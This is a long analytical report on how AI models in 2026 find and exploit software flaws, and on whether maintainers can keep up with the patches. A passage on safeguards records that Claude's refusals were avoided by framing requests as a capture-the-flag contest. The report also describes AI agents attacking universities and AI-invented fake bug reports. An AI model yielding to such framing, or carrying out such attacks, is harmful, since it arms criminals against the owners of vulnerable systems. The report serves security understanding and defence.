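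Dohr thought investors had overreacted, because most of these companies do different work from Claude Code Security, which checks source code before anyone runs it. CrowdStrike, for example, watches working computers for intruders. Only the makers of code-scanning tools, such as Veracode and Snyk, faced direct competition. The shares recovered some ground within days. Later in the year, The Information's *CrowdStrike and Okta Trade at Big Premiums Despite Unproven AI Payoff* (2026) reported that an index of cybersecurity companies had risen 41% in 2026, against 11% for the S&P 500, as investors bet that fear of AI attacks would increase spending on defence. The February fall reflected investors' views about who would sell security tools, since expecting attackers to gain the advantage would have given them some reason to buy.

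Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to read its wording with care. Dohr repeated the launch announcement's exaggerated claim that all 500 flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. But anyone can check the overflow in CGIF's public code, and Mozilla, which had no reason to flatter Anthropic, confirmed the flaws in Firefox. A host of the podcast pointed out that AI companies also have a commercial reason to make their models good at this work, since customers' main objection to AI-written code is that it will be insecure. Suspicion is most useful for claims that outsiders couldn't check, especially those about whether defenders had a "window" and how soon it would close.

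### People who thought finding flaws was the easy part

Some commentators did not dispute the findings but thought Anthropic was speeding up the wrong step. Mitch Ashley is an industry analyst at Futurum, which advises technology companies and discloses business ties with those he wrote about. In *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?*, Ashley (2026) fully agreed that defenders were in a race with attackers and described it as having "a closing window". He thought defenders were in danger of losing because "discovery was never the constraint".

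He reasoned from manufacturing, where speeding up any step other than the slowest doesn't increase a factory's output because work piles up elsewhere. When software companies automated the assembly of their programs, they found that testing was too slow. After they automated testing, release approvals were too slow. Ashley argued that a decade of tools for catching flaws earlier in development had disappointed for the same reason, since people still had to triage each flaw, check the patch and deploy it. Finding more flaws lengthens their queue, so he urged companies to build tools for those later steps instead.

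The argument is persuasive, but Ashley supported it with analogies and gave no figures on how long any step takes. He also treated Anthropic's remark that 90-day windows "may not hold up" as an admission that they were already failing. "Never" is also too strong. Carlini described a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that Claude found after 22 years, and until then the constraint was that nobody had reported it.

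Dohr had different doubts. He argued that many break-ins result from a badly configured system, a weak login process or a careless user, which reading source code will not reveal. He also expected attackers and defenders to get faster together, leaving the balance between them "fundamentally unaffected", though he offered no measurements.

The most thorough case against simply patching faster came from the host of the *Open Source Security* podcast, in a blog post called *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*. He thought models had probably already overtaken expert researchers in speed and scale, and he worried about the consequences even if every vulnerability report was correct. Many maintainers are close to burnout, and security fixes are harder and more stressful to write than ordinary ones. Their users would face hundreds of security updates a week, when many organisations already can't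 meet a 90-day deadline. He expected improvement to take time and to come from patient researchers who help overworked projects with their patches.

Carlini, whose post had called for speed, held much the same view of repairs. Fixing a flaw means understanding its cause and not breaking anything users depend on. He didn't want to send developers 500 AI-written patches, because reviewing them would take almost as long as writing them. One of the hosts estimated that Mozilla's engineers had spent roughly twice as long fixing the Firefox flaws as Anthropic had spent finding them. Carlini didn't know the figure, but agreed that fixing flaws was harder than finding them.

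### Safeguards and OpenAI's tighter release

Hacker News user LoganDark objected to Anthropic's plan to block suspicious requests, saying the company was celebrating a tool for securing open-source software while making it harder to use for that purpose. LoganDark argued that an attacker would put much more effort into getting around the blocks than a developer who just wanted to check their own code. Anthropic had already conceded that the blocks would cause friction, so the disagreement was about whether they would stop enough attackers to be worth it.

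Carlini's account suggests that the model's own refusals were easy to avoid. His team used the public version of Claude and told it that it was playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition with practice targets, partly "so that the model doesn't refuse". A criminal could tell Claude the same thing. Anthropic's probes might still have detected the activity. The host of *Open Source Security* thought that preventing misuse was "probably impossible" anyway, because attackers could turn to other companies' models or to ones whose weights are free to download.

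OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same day as Opus 4.6 and handled the risk differently. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. Paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming, but OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which lets customers build the model into their own programs and run it at scale. It also reserved some sensitive uses for security professionals it had vetted. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack, and described the limits as a precaution.

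OpenAI's approach fits the idea of a race better than Anthropic's did, because vetting people first gives defenders a head start that a general release does not. However, an unpaid maintainer is less likely than a large security firm to pass vetting. Anthropic moved towards the same solution within months, with its restrictions on Mythos Preview and its verification programme.

### How views changed after March

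By the time of the podcast, Carlini had newer results, which he had also presented at Unprompted, a conference on AI and security. On one slide, he called Claude a better vulnerability researcher than he was. He qualified this on the podcast, saying he thought he would still win if both had 300 lines of code and equal time, but that Claude, unlike him, could read every file in the Linux kernel. The 22-year-old flaw was in the kernel's file-sharing service. If one computer locked a file under a very long name and a second computer then requested the same lock, the service copied the name into a space too small to hold it. Fuzzers were unlikely to send the right messages from two computers in the right order.

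He had also tried software where bugs don't cause crashes. In Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites, Claude found that a visitor with no account could insert commands into a database query and take over as administrator. Claude also wrote the exploit. Ghost had no previous critical flaw on record. This is only one case, but it is evidence that Opus 4.6 could find more than the memory errors that made up the original 500.

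Ptacek's essay made the process sound cleaner than Carlini did. Ptacek described a short script that prompts Claude to attack a project from each of its files in turn, then has Claude check the resulting reports, with a success rate of "almost 100%". He presented this as the source of the 500 flaws, but Carlini had said that most came from the older OSS-Fuzz work. Carlini also described Claude altering a program early in a session, forgetting the change, and later reporting it as a vulnerability. A second copy of Claude usually caught such errors, but Carlini still checked each of these reports by hand before sending it.

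Both men were gloomier about the race than Anthropic had been in February. Ptacek argued that most organisations had been safe largely because skilled attackers were scarce and spent their time on valuable targets such as browsers. With AI to do the work, attackers could aim at everything. Browser and phone makers would cope, because they are rich and update their products automatically. But regional banks and hospitals are full of routers, printers and databases that somebody has to patch in person, so the advice to "move quickly" is not much use to them.

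Carlini later linked the warning to installing patches, which his February post had not done. He said most real attacks succeed because someone forgot to update a service or configured it badly. He was very worried that models would let unskilled people find such machines, but he couldn't measure the danger without scanning strangers' computers. He didn't know whether to worry more about that or about new zero-days, or whether defenders could ever find all the flaws, since each better model might find ones that the last had missed. A Slashdot user had raised the same problem in February, arguing that only the number of flaws remaining matters, because an attacker can vary the prompt and find what Anthropic's search did not. At some entry points, Claude succeeded in two of 20 attempts, which suggests that a single search misses many flaws.

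Two of the veterans Ptacek consulted thought he was going too far. One, at a large software company, expected layers of defence such as sandboxes to keep flaws hard to exploit even after they became easy to find. The other doubted that models could reproduce the many techniques that experts have never written down.

Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho, replied publicly on 6 April in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*. Martin has catalogued vulnerabilities for much of his career. His blog's biography, *About Jericho*, and his InfoconDB speaker profile, *Brian Martin*, both describe him as a former content manager of the Open Source Vulnerability Database. The profile adds that he sat on the CVE Editorial Board.

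Martin called himself an AI sceptic but agreed with Ptacek about the direction of change, though he was unsure how fast it would come. A couple of years earlier, he had asked ChatGPT to look for a simple type of web flaw, and it invented every flaw it reported, along with some of the files that supposedly contained them. That result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. He also thought that results like Carlini's required considerable time training a model for the task, which contradicts Carlini's description of using a short script and a commercially available model.

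Martin was more convincing about attackers. Layered defences may protect a browser, but not a website that passes a visitor's commands straight to its database. People who test companies' defences for a living told him they still got in with their old favourite methods. If so, attackers don't need AI to find rare flaws, and defenders have plenty of familiar problems to fix first. He added that AI software was also creating work for defenders, and counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days in a single AI program, OpenClaw.

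Willison recommended Ptacek's essay in a 3 April post named after it, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Willison, 2026), and started a separate category on his blog for AI security research. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations four days later, he wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

Schneier (2026) became more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* on 8 June, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complaining that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims without question. He still accepted that the company was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but said that hardly any had patches. He also found something about the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

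Part of the secrecy has an innocent explanation, since most of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Several of Schneier's readers also suggested that maintainers were overwhelmed. Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws was less well supported. One reader pointed out that he couldn't know this without the data he accused Anthropic of withholding. Schneier, who had been impressed by the original findings, was making the same complaint about secrecy that the forums had made in February.

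By late summer, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, had adopted its view that defenders were in a race with attackers. In an essay called *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI-powered attackers would soon find old flaws in many existing systems, though he thought AI might favour defenders in the end. OpenAI also published advice on finding and fixing flaws with AI agents, titled *The defender's window is closing*. The advice drew on the company's experience of using its own product, Codex, to secure its systems. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was selling a tool to counter the danger it warned about.

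## Can attackers do the same, and how fast?

Anthropic and OpenAI both expected attackers to gain the same abilities as defenders. That might not have happened if models had become good at finding flaws but stayed poor at writing exploits, or if the companies with the best models had kept them away from criminals. Criminals might also have had good models but seldom used them to break in, because using stolen passwords was easier.

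### From patch to exploit

Anthropic tested exploit writing most thoroughly in its study of 8 June. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models security patches that Mozilla and Microsoft had already published, and measured how long the models took to turn them into working exploits. Starting from a patch is easier than starting from nothing, but it is realistic, because attackers do a large share of their harm through N-days, which are vulnerabilities that already have a public patch.

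The first test used 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, from versions released in February and March. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after the repair, but had no internet access. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's programmers had written to check the repair, since it could have given away how to trigger the flaw. Six models made three attempts at each patch.

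The models first had to crash the old version without crashing the repaired one. Claude Opus 4.5 managed this for 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes, but the last took roughly three hours. The researchers repeated this step 50 times per patch with three of the models to find out how much luck was involved. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

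The difference between the models was larger when they had to turn a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all of them within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two. Opus 4.6, the model behind the February warning, wrote one, as did Sonnet 4.6. The other two models wrote none.

Windows was a harder target because the models had only compiled programs to compare. They also had standard tools and Microsoft's short public notices to help them. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw could let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it.

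Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows through 13 of the flaws, Opus 4.8 through 15 and Mythos Preview through 18. Mythos Preview's 18 crashes took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. It was also the only model to take full control, using 8 different exploits that cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts.

Microsoft publishes an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which customers can use to decide what to patch first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely targets. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14, and took full control through at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Turning a crash into an exploit takes more work, so this doesn't make all 13 ratings wrong. But Microsoft based its ratings on what human experts find difficult, and Xiao and colleagues suggested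 that it may need to revise them.

### Hours against days

The table compares the times from both tests with the time that users would have waited for the fixes.

| Time after the patch became public | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | First crash | |
| 31 minutes | | First crash |
| Just under 1 hour | First exploit | |
| 5.7 hours | | Last of 8 exploits |
| About 12 hours | Last of 8 exploits | |
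| Day 7 | | Autopatch has typically offered the patch to 90% of a fleet |
| Day 11 | | Autopatch forces a restart |
| Day 19 (median) | Mozilla ships the release containing the fix | |

The 5.7-hour figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, and the rest from Xiao and colleagues. They timed each flaw separately and counted the fastest of three attempts, so the table describes an attacker who works on every patch at once and can pay for the failed attempts. They had also spent about two hours beforehand preparing the Windows files for comparison, so a real attacker would have needed closer to eight hours. That still leaves more than ten days before Autopatch forces a restart.

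In one case, Mythos Preview took less than an hour to write an exploit for a Firefox flaw whose fix had appeared in Mozilla's public code 18 days before the corrected browser was released. An actual attacker would probably have a shorter head start, because the researchers gave the model the right change, and an attacker would first have to work out which of Mozilla's many code changes fixed security flaws. Mozilla has also moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

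Exploits used to take much longer, a month or more for most of the flaws in Mandiant's 2020 analysis. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, took about two weeks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change because the older figures may include time when nobody was trying, whereas Anthropic counted only from when Claude began work. Even so, this difference can't explain most of the fall from weeks to hours.

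### What the study left out

An exploit for SpiderMonkey alone would not give an attacker control of a Firefox user's computer. The researchers ran SpiderMonkey outside the full browser, so Claude didn't have to get past the browser's other defences. This limitation was serious in June but has mattered less since October, when Anthropic published its attacks on Chrome and Safari.

In another demonstration the same month, the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an attack on Chrome in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). The attack combined three flaws, all since fixed by Google, and let XBOW run its own code on Windows. XBOW's researchers are specialists, though, and a beginner using the same model might have failed.

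Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the June study. An outsider using Opus 4.8 would have to get around them, perhaps by posing as a contestant in a hacking competition, as Carlini's team did with an earlier model. The study therefore shows what Claude can do without them, but gives little evidence of how much of that a criminal could get from it.

An attacker who has an exploit still has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that exploit writing had been the step that depended most on scarce experts, which seems right. They also wrote that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, which seems too strong. Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows patches, and it worked in a test environment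 that Anthropic's own experts built. The operator would at least need to know how to set up something similar.

Although the company was testing its own product, some independent evidence supports Anthropic on poorly defended targets, which include many of the world's hospitals and small businesses. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks and concluded that it could exploit systems with weak security. AISI has left tests on hardened networks, where defenders watch for intruders and respond to them, for later.

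### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

If Mythos Preview was an outlier, attackers might have to wait years for a comparable model. Three days after the N-day study, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately and reached a different conclusion for each.

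For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that this was partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. It also found that several tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models.

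The index has weaknesses. Some of its scores came from AI companies' own tests, including one from Anthropic that contributed to Mythos Preview's lead. In another test that raised Mythos Preview's score, the testers had disabled standard security protections. But AISI's results are broadly consistent with the index. Mythos Preview completed an entire attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model in the comparison had completed one.

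Seven months is a large lead for an AI model, but it gives a hospital little time to replace old equipment. If progress had merely stayed on trend, other models would have caught up with the April version around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Epoch AI's estimate supports both Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits and its warning that the advantage wouldn't last.

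Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. It counted high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The increase may partly reflect spending, because Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

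Results from curl, the data-transfer tool, suggest this. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools the project had used before. Those tools had already checked the code, so there may have been little left to find.

This gives some support to Schneier, who had said that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI was milder in its conclusion. It thought the model made fewer false reports and judged severity better, which saves people a lot of checking. But attackers don't need Mythos Preview to find flaws, because publicly available models were already good at it, as Opus 4.6 had shown in February.

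### Who can get a capable model?

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because customers reach it through a service the company controls, so it can refuse an applicant or close a suspicious account. No company can do this with an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Attackers can remove any safeguards from such a model without the developer knowing.

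Many services that companies control are still cheap and easy to use. In November, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. The case shows that a beginner can find something worth an attacker's time, which fits Ptacek's worry that AI would reach targets skilled attackers used to ignore. It doesn't show that beginners can now break into browsers, because an add-on like this has probably had far less scrutiny than Firefox.

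There is less evidence about open-weight models. Booz Allen, an American defence and consulting company, runs a set of tests called the Cyber Weapon Index. One part tests whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs, and another tests whether it can take over a simulated Windows network from start to finish. Adrian Sanabria, who writes the security newsletter The Defender's Initiative, reported in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that only Mythos could reliably take over the network in the first round. Less than a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could too.

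By Sanabria's reading of the charts, three other models sometimes succeeded, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Anthropic had first given a Mythos model to its partners in April, so about five months later anyone could download a model that occasionally did the same job. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try many targets, although each failure costs money and gives defenders a chance to notice.

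Booz Allen's researchers expected all models to do well on both tests within another six months, by about March 2027. If they are right, open-weight models will have taken less than a year to match the first Mythos model on this task. Sanabria had reservations about what that would mean in practice. Booz Allen gave no costs, and he thought even a bill in the tens of thousands of dollars might deter attackers until open-weight models became reliable. He also assumed that nobody had been defending the simulated network.

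Open-weight models may be closer to the leading models at finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup whose work Epoch AI cites, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But AISLE tested the models on known flaws, which are easier to recognise than new ones are to find in a large program. In June, Axios wrote that some open-source models were finding bugs at a level similar to Mythos, but it did not name the models or give evidence.

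A model only months behind the leaders can still be much less capable, because the leading models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had put the doubling time at eight months. At the faster rate, a model six months behind the leaders would handle tasks only about two-fifths as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

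Defenders with access to the best models therefore have an advantage over attackers who depend on free ones, at least in demanding work. But that advantage does little to protect a hospital running software with a year-old flaw, because attackers only need a model good enough to exploit that flaw, however much better the leading models have become.

### What attackers have done with patches

Google's figures suggest that attackers have become faster at using known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the first eight months of 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 vulnerabilities in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). By then, attackers had exploited 141 of the year's vulnerabilities, or nearly 18 a month, compared with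 127 in all of 2025, or fewer than 11 a month.

Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning dangerous flaws into exploits, rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". Kelli Vanderlee, one of its analysts, thought attackers might find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to look for new flaws. The totals can't confirm this, because with twice as many flaws becoming public each month, attackers would have had more to choose from even without AI.

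More direct evidence came on 16 November, when Google described a system that attackers were using to turn patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) both reported that it worked without human involvement. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), Google found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. The system watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each one fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

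Xiao and colleagues had tested much the same process five months earlier, but these attackers aimed at web applications, which often lack the layers of protection that make a browser hard to attack. They had also automated the later steps, which Anthropic had left out of its study. Exploit_agent is the strongest evidence that, outside a laboratory, a patch can now lead to an attack within hours.

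Attackers can also benefit when defenders use AI to find a flaw. In October, researchers rushed to repair a major flaw that AI had discovered in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how the details leaked online and attempts to exploit the flaw surged before the repair work was over. The attackers may not have used AI, since they needed only the leaked details.

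### What attackers have done with new flaws

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the group planned to use it against many targets at once, but mistakes in setting it up probably interfered with the plan. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed.

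Four months later, Sanabria had seen little evidence that attackers were routinely creating zero-days with AI, and no increase in zero-day use overall. He asked readers to tell him if he was missing something. He thought attackers were using AI for tasks where it clearly saved them effort, such as improving fraudulent emails, copying websites and carrying out parts of an attack. In his view, they had little reason to look for new flaws while they could still break in through ones that were years old.

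Google's September report broadly agreed with him, but a moderate increase would be hard to see because the number of zero-days that attackers use varies considerably from year to year. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG: 90 zero-day flaws exploited in 2025*. Ten or fifteen extra cases caused by AI could look like normal variation. Investigators also can't count a zero-day until somebody catches an attacker using it.

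In November, Amazon published a well-documented case of AI agents finding a new flaw during an attack. Amazon had begun investigating on 10 September, six days before Sanabria's post. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reported that Amazon had found a publicly accessible server running Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents. Cairn's makers intended it for testing an organisation's own defences. The operator, who wrote in Simplified Chinese, had given it the addresses of university computers in East Asia and told it to gain access, leaving the agents to plan the rest.

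The agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for medical imaging, and used it to break into one university. The operator then used it against a second university. Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it could find no earlier fix, report or mention of it. The maintainers have since fixed it. By 24 November the US government had added it to its list of exploited flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

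This case is more informative than most because Amazon could read the operator's instructions and the history of what the agents had done, including their failures. In one failed attempt, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours, including an attempt to exploit Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. In another, they tried over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords for more than six hours. So AI agents did break into real organisations through a new flaw, but they also wasted much effort on targets that had basic security in place. MONAI Label is also specialised software, and its code has probably had much less scrutiny than a browser's.

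Other groups use similar tools. Gambit Security, which had studied Cairn in September, found criminals using Cairn to break into online retailers, and Google saw it in attacks on American aerospace companies. In November the FBI warned about a tool called Artex, which can run on any large language model, so no single company's safeguards can stop it. Attackers had used it against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. Microsoft linked Artex to Chinese state-backed hackers who had attacked ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. These cases show that criminals and states now use AI to carry out much of an attack, though most are not evidence that AI found a new flaw.

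The known cases may be unrepresentative. Google and Amazon both made their November discoveries on servers that attackers had left open. More careful attackers, including the best-funded state groups, would be less likely to make that mistake, so there are probably other cases that nobody has found.

Sanabria attributed the lack of new zero-days to attackers avoiding extra work unless forced to do it. At the universities, old flaws and guessed passwords had failed, and the only successful attempt used a new flaw. The agents found it in 11 minutes, much less time than they had spent guessing passwords.

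## Can the people who write fixes keep up?

Faster attacks would do less harm if maintainers could repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Maintainers were falling behind by 22 May, when Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Several had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

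The company also said that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that already have a patch. Anthropic estimated that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then, so the average leaves out the other 455, however long they had been waiting.

### From candidates to patches

The 2 November version of Anthropic's public dashboard covers a year of its open-source findings and starts with 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Some will turn out to be harmless, or crashes that can't happen in real use, like those Carlini described. Comparing the 37,966 with the number of patches is therefore unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws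 that nobody has reported and that may not exist.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and found 6,009 (94.2%) valid. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the firms prioritize findings that look serious. Anthropic's count of valid findings also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

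Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of these. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. The 94.2% therefore doesn't cover most of the reports that maintainers received. The firms had also confirmed about 4,100 findings that they had not yet passed on. Some of those were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. So part of the delay occurs before maintainers hear about a flaw and fix time begins.

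Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. By 22 May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reports and 97 patches, about 6%. Over the next five months, the share patched doubled, but the number of reports without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic's total grew by more than six reports for every new patch it learned of.

The 12% fix rate is low partly because many of the reports are new. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, tracks Project Glasswing mainly through Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found about 2,300 entries marked as reported or fixed in early September, less than half the November total. Even if all 629 patches had been for those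 older reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of them, leaving a large backlog.

Anthropic also misses some patches, because it has to search for unannounced fixes itself, using Claude. In May it gave this as one of three reasons for the low patch count, which Schneier had found suspicious. The second was that most of the reports were still early in their 90-day window, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. Those patches arrived, but so did thousands of new reports. The third was that Mythos Preview was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The later figures support this third reason best.

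### VulnCheck's lower count

On 9 November, Garrity reported far fewer fixes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, compared with more than 1,650 marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, and called this "a staggering failure". The ledger had been behind the dashboard from the start, when Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported just 27 fixes in it.

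| Version | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked as fixed in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, explains most of the difference. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Garrity counted only the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. His numbers fit this explanation, since the 217 fixed entries and the 4,866 he classed as reported but unfixed add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of reports. So the other 412 patched flaws are probably among the 4,866, with statuses that haven't been updated.

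Garrity claimed that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes in two months while adding nearly 12,000 findings, but the dashboard shows that the number of patches rose by 208 over the same period. He was right that the records don't match. In September, Anthropic's separate list of CVEs had 70 entries, while its main ledger showed 82. Outsiders can't use the ledger to confirm that the 629 patches exist.

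Garrity also seems to have misread the duplicates. He had warned that the longer Anthropic held findings, the more likely others were to find and fix the flaws first, and he took the sudden rise in duplicates as proof. In the ledger, however, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same flaw. If others already knew about the flaw, the entry is withdrawn instead. Maintainers had patched 18 findings before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for his warning.

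Anthropic says that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates, so some maintainers had received the same flaw more than once. In November it stopped counting these and some withdrawn findings, which lowered three of its totals, including the number of unverified reports it had sent directly to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company put this number at nearly 5,000 on 8 October. By 2 November, its dashboard showed 3,225. If duplicates account for most of the drop, about a third of the unverified reports contained nothing new for maintainers.

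Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment on VulnCheck's analysis when the article appeared. Garrity had asked how the rate of valid findings could rise to 94.2% while duplicates increased. This is possible because known flaws count as valid by definition, according to the notes on Anthropic's dashboard.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is a stronger criticism. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Overrating flaws wastes maintainers' time because they use severity to decide what to fix first.

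He also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two, including the Ghost flaw that Carlini had described. Garrity took the low number as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, but it could also be low because maintainers learned of the flaws before attackers did.

### curl

These totals don't show how much work a report creates for the person who receives it. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, has documented that work in detail. Curl is a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, and in 2025 its security team had seven experienced maintainers. The team was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and most did not describe a real security problem.

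AI had made up many of the bad reports. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show one about a function that did not exist, supported by a fake debugging session and a crash that never happened. The project had been paying people who found vulnerabilities, which gave them a reason to submit anything that looked plausible. In January it announced that it would end the payments, and it did so on 1 February 2026, days before Anthropic's warning.

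The fakes became rare, but people kept sending reports, and most were now competent. A maintainer can dismiss an obvious fake quickly, but investigating a good report takes hours or days. Different people also run the same AI tools and report the same flaws. Stenberg found that fixing a vulnerability was usually quick once the team had confirmed it, so most of the work at curl goes into deciding whether there is a vulnerability to fix.

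For a time in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded, and added, "We aim to not drown." From 26 October the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. More than 90% of past submissions were below high severity.

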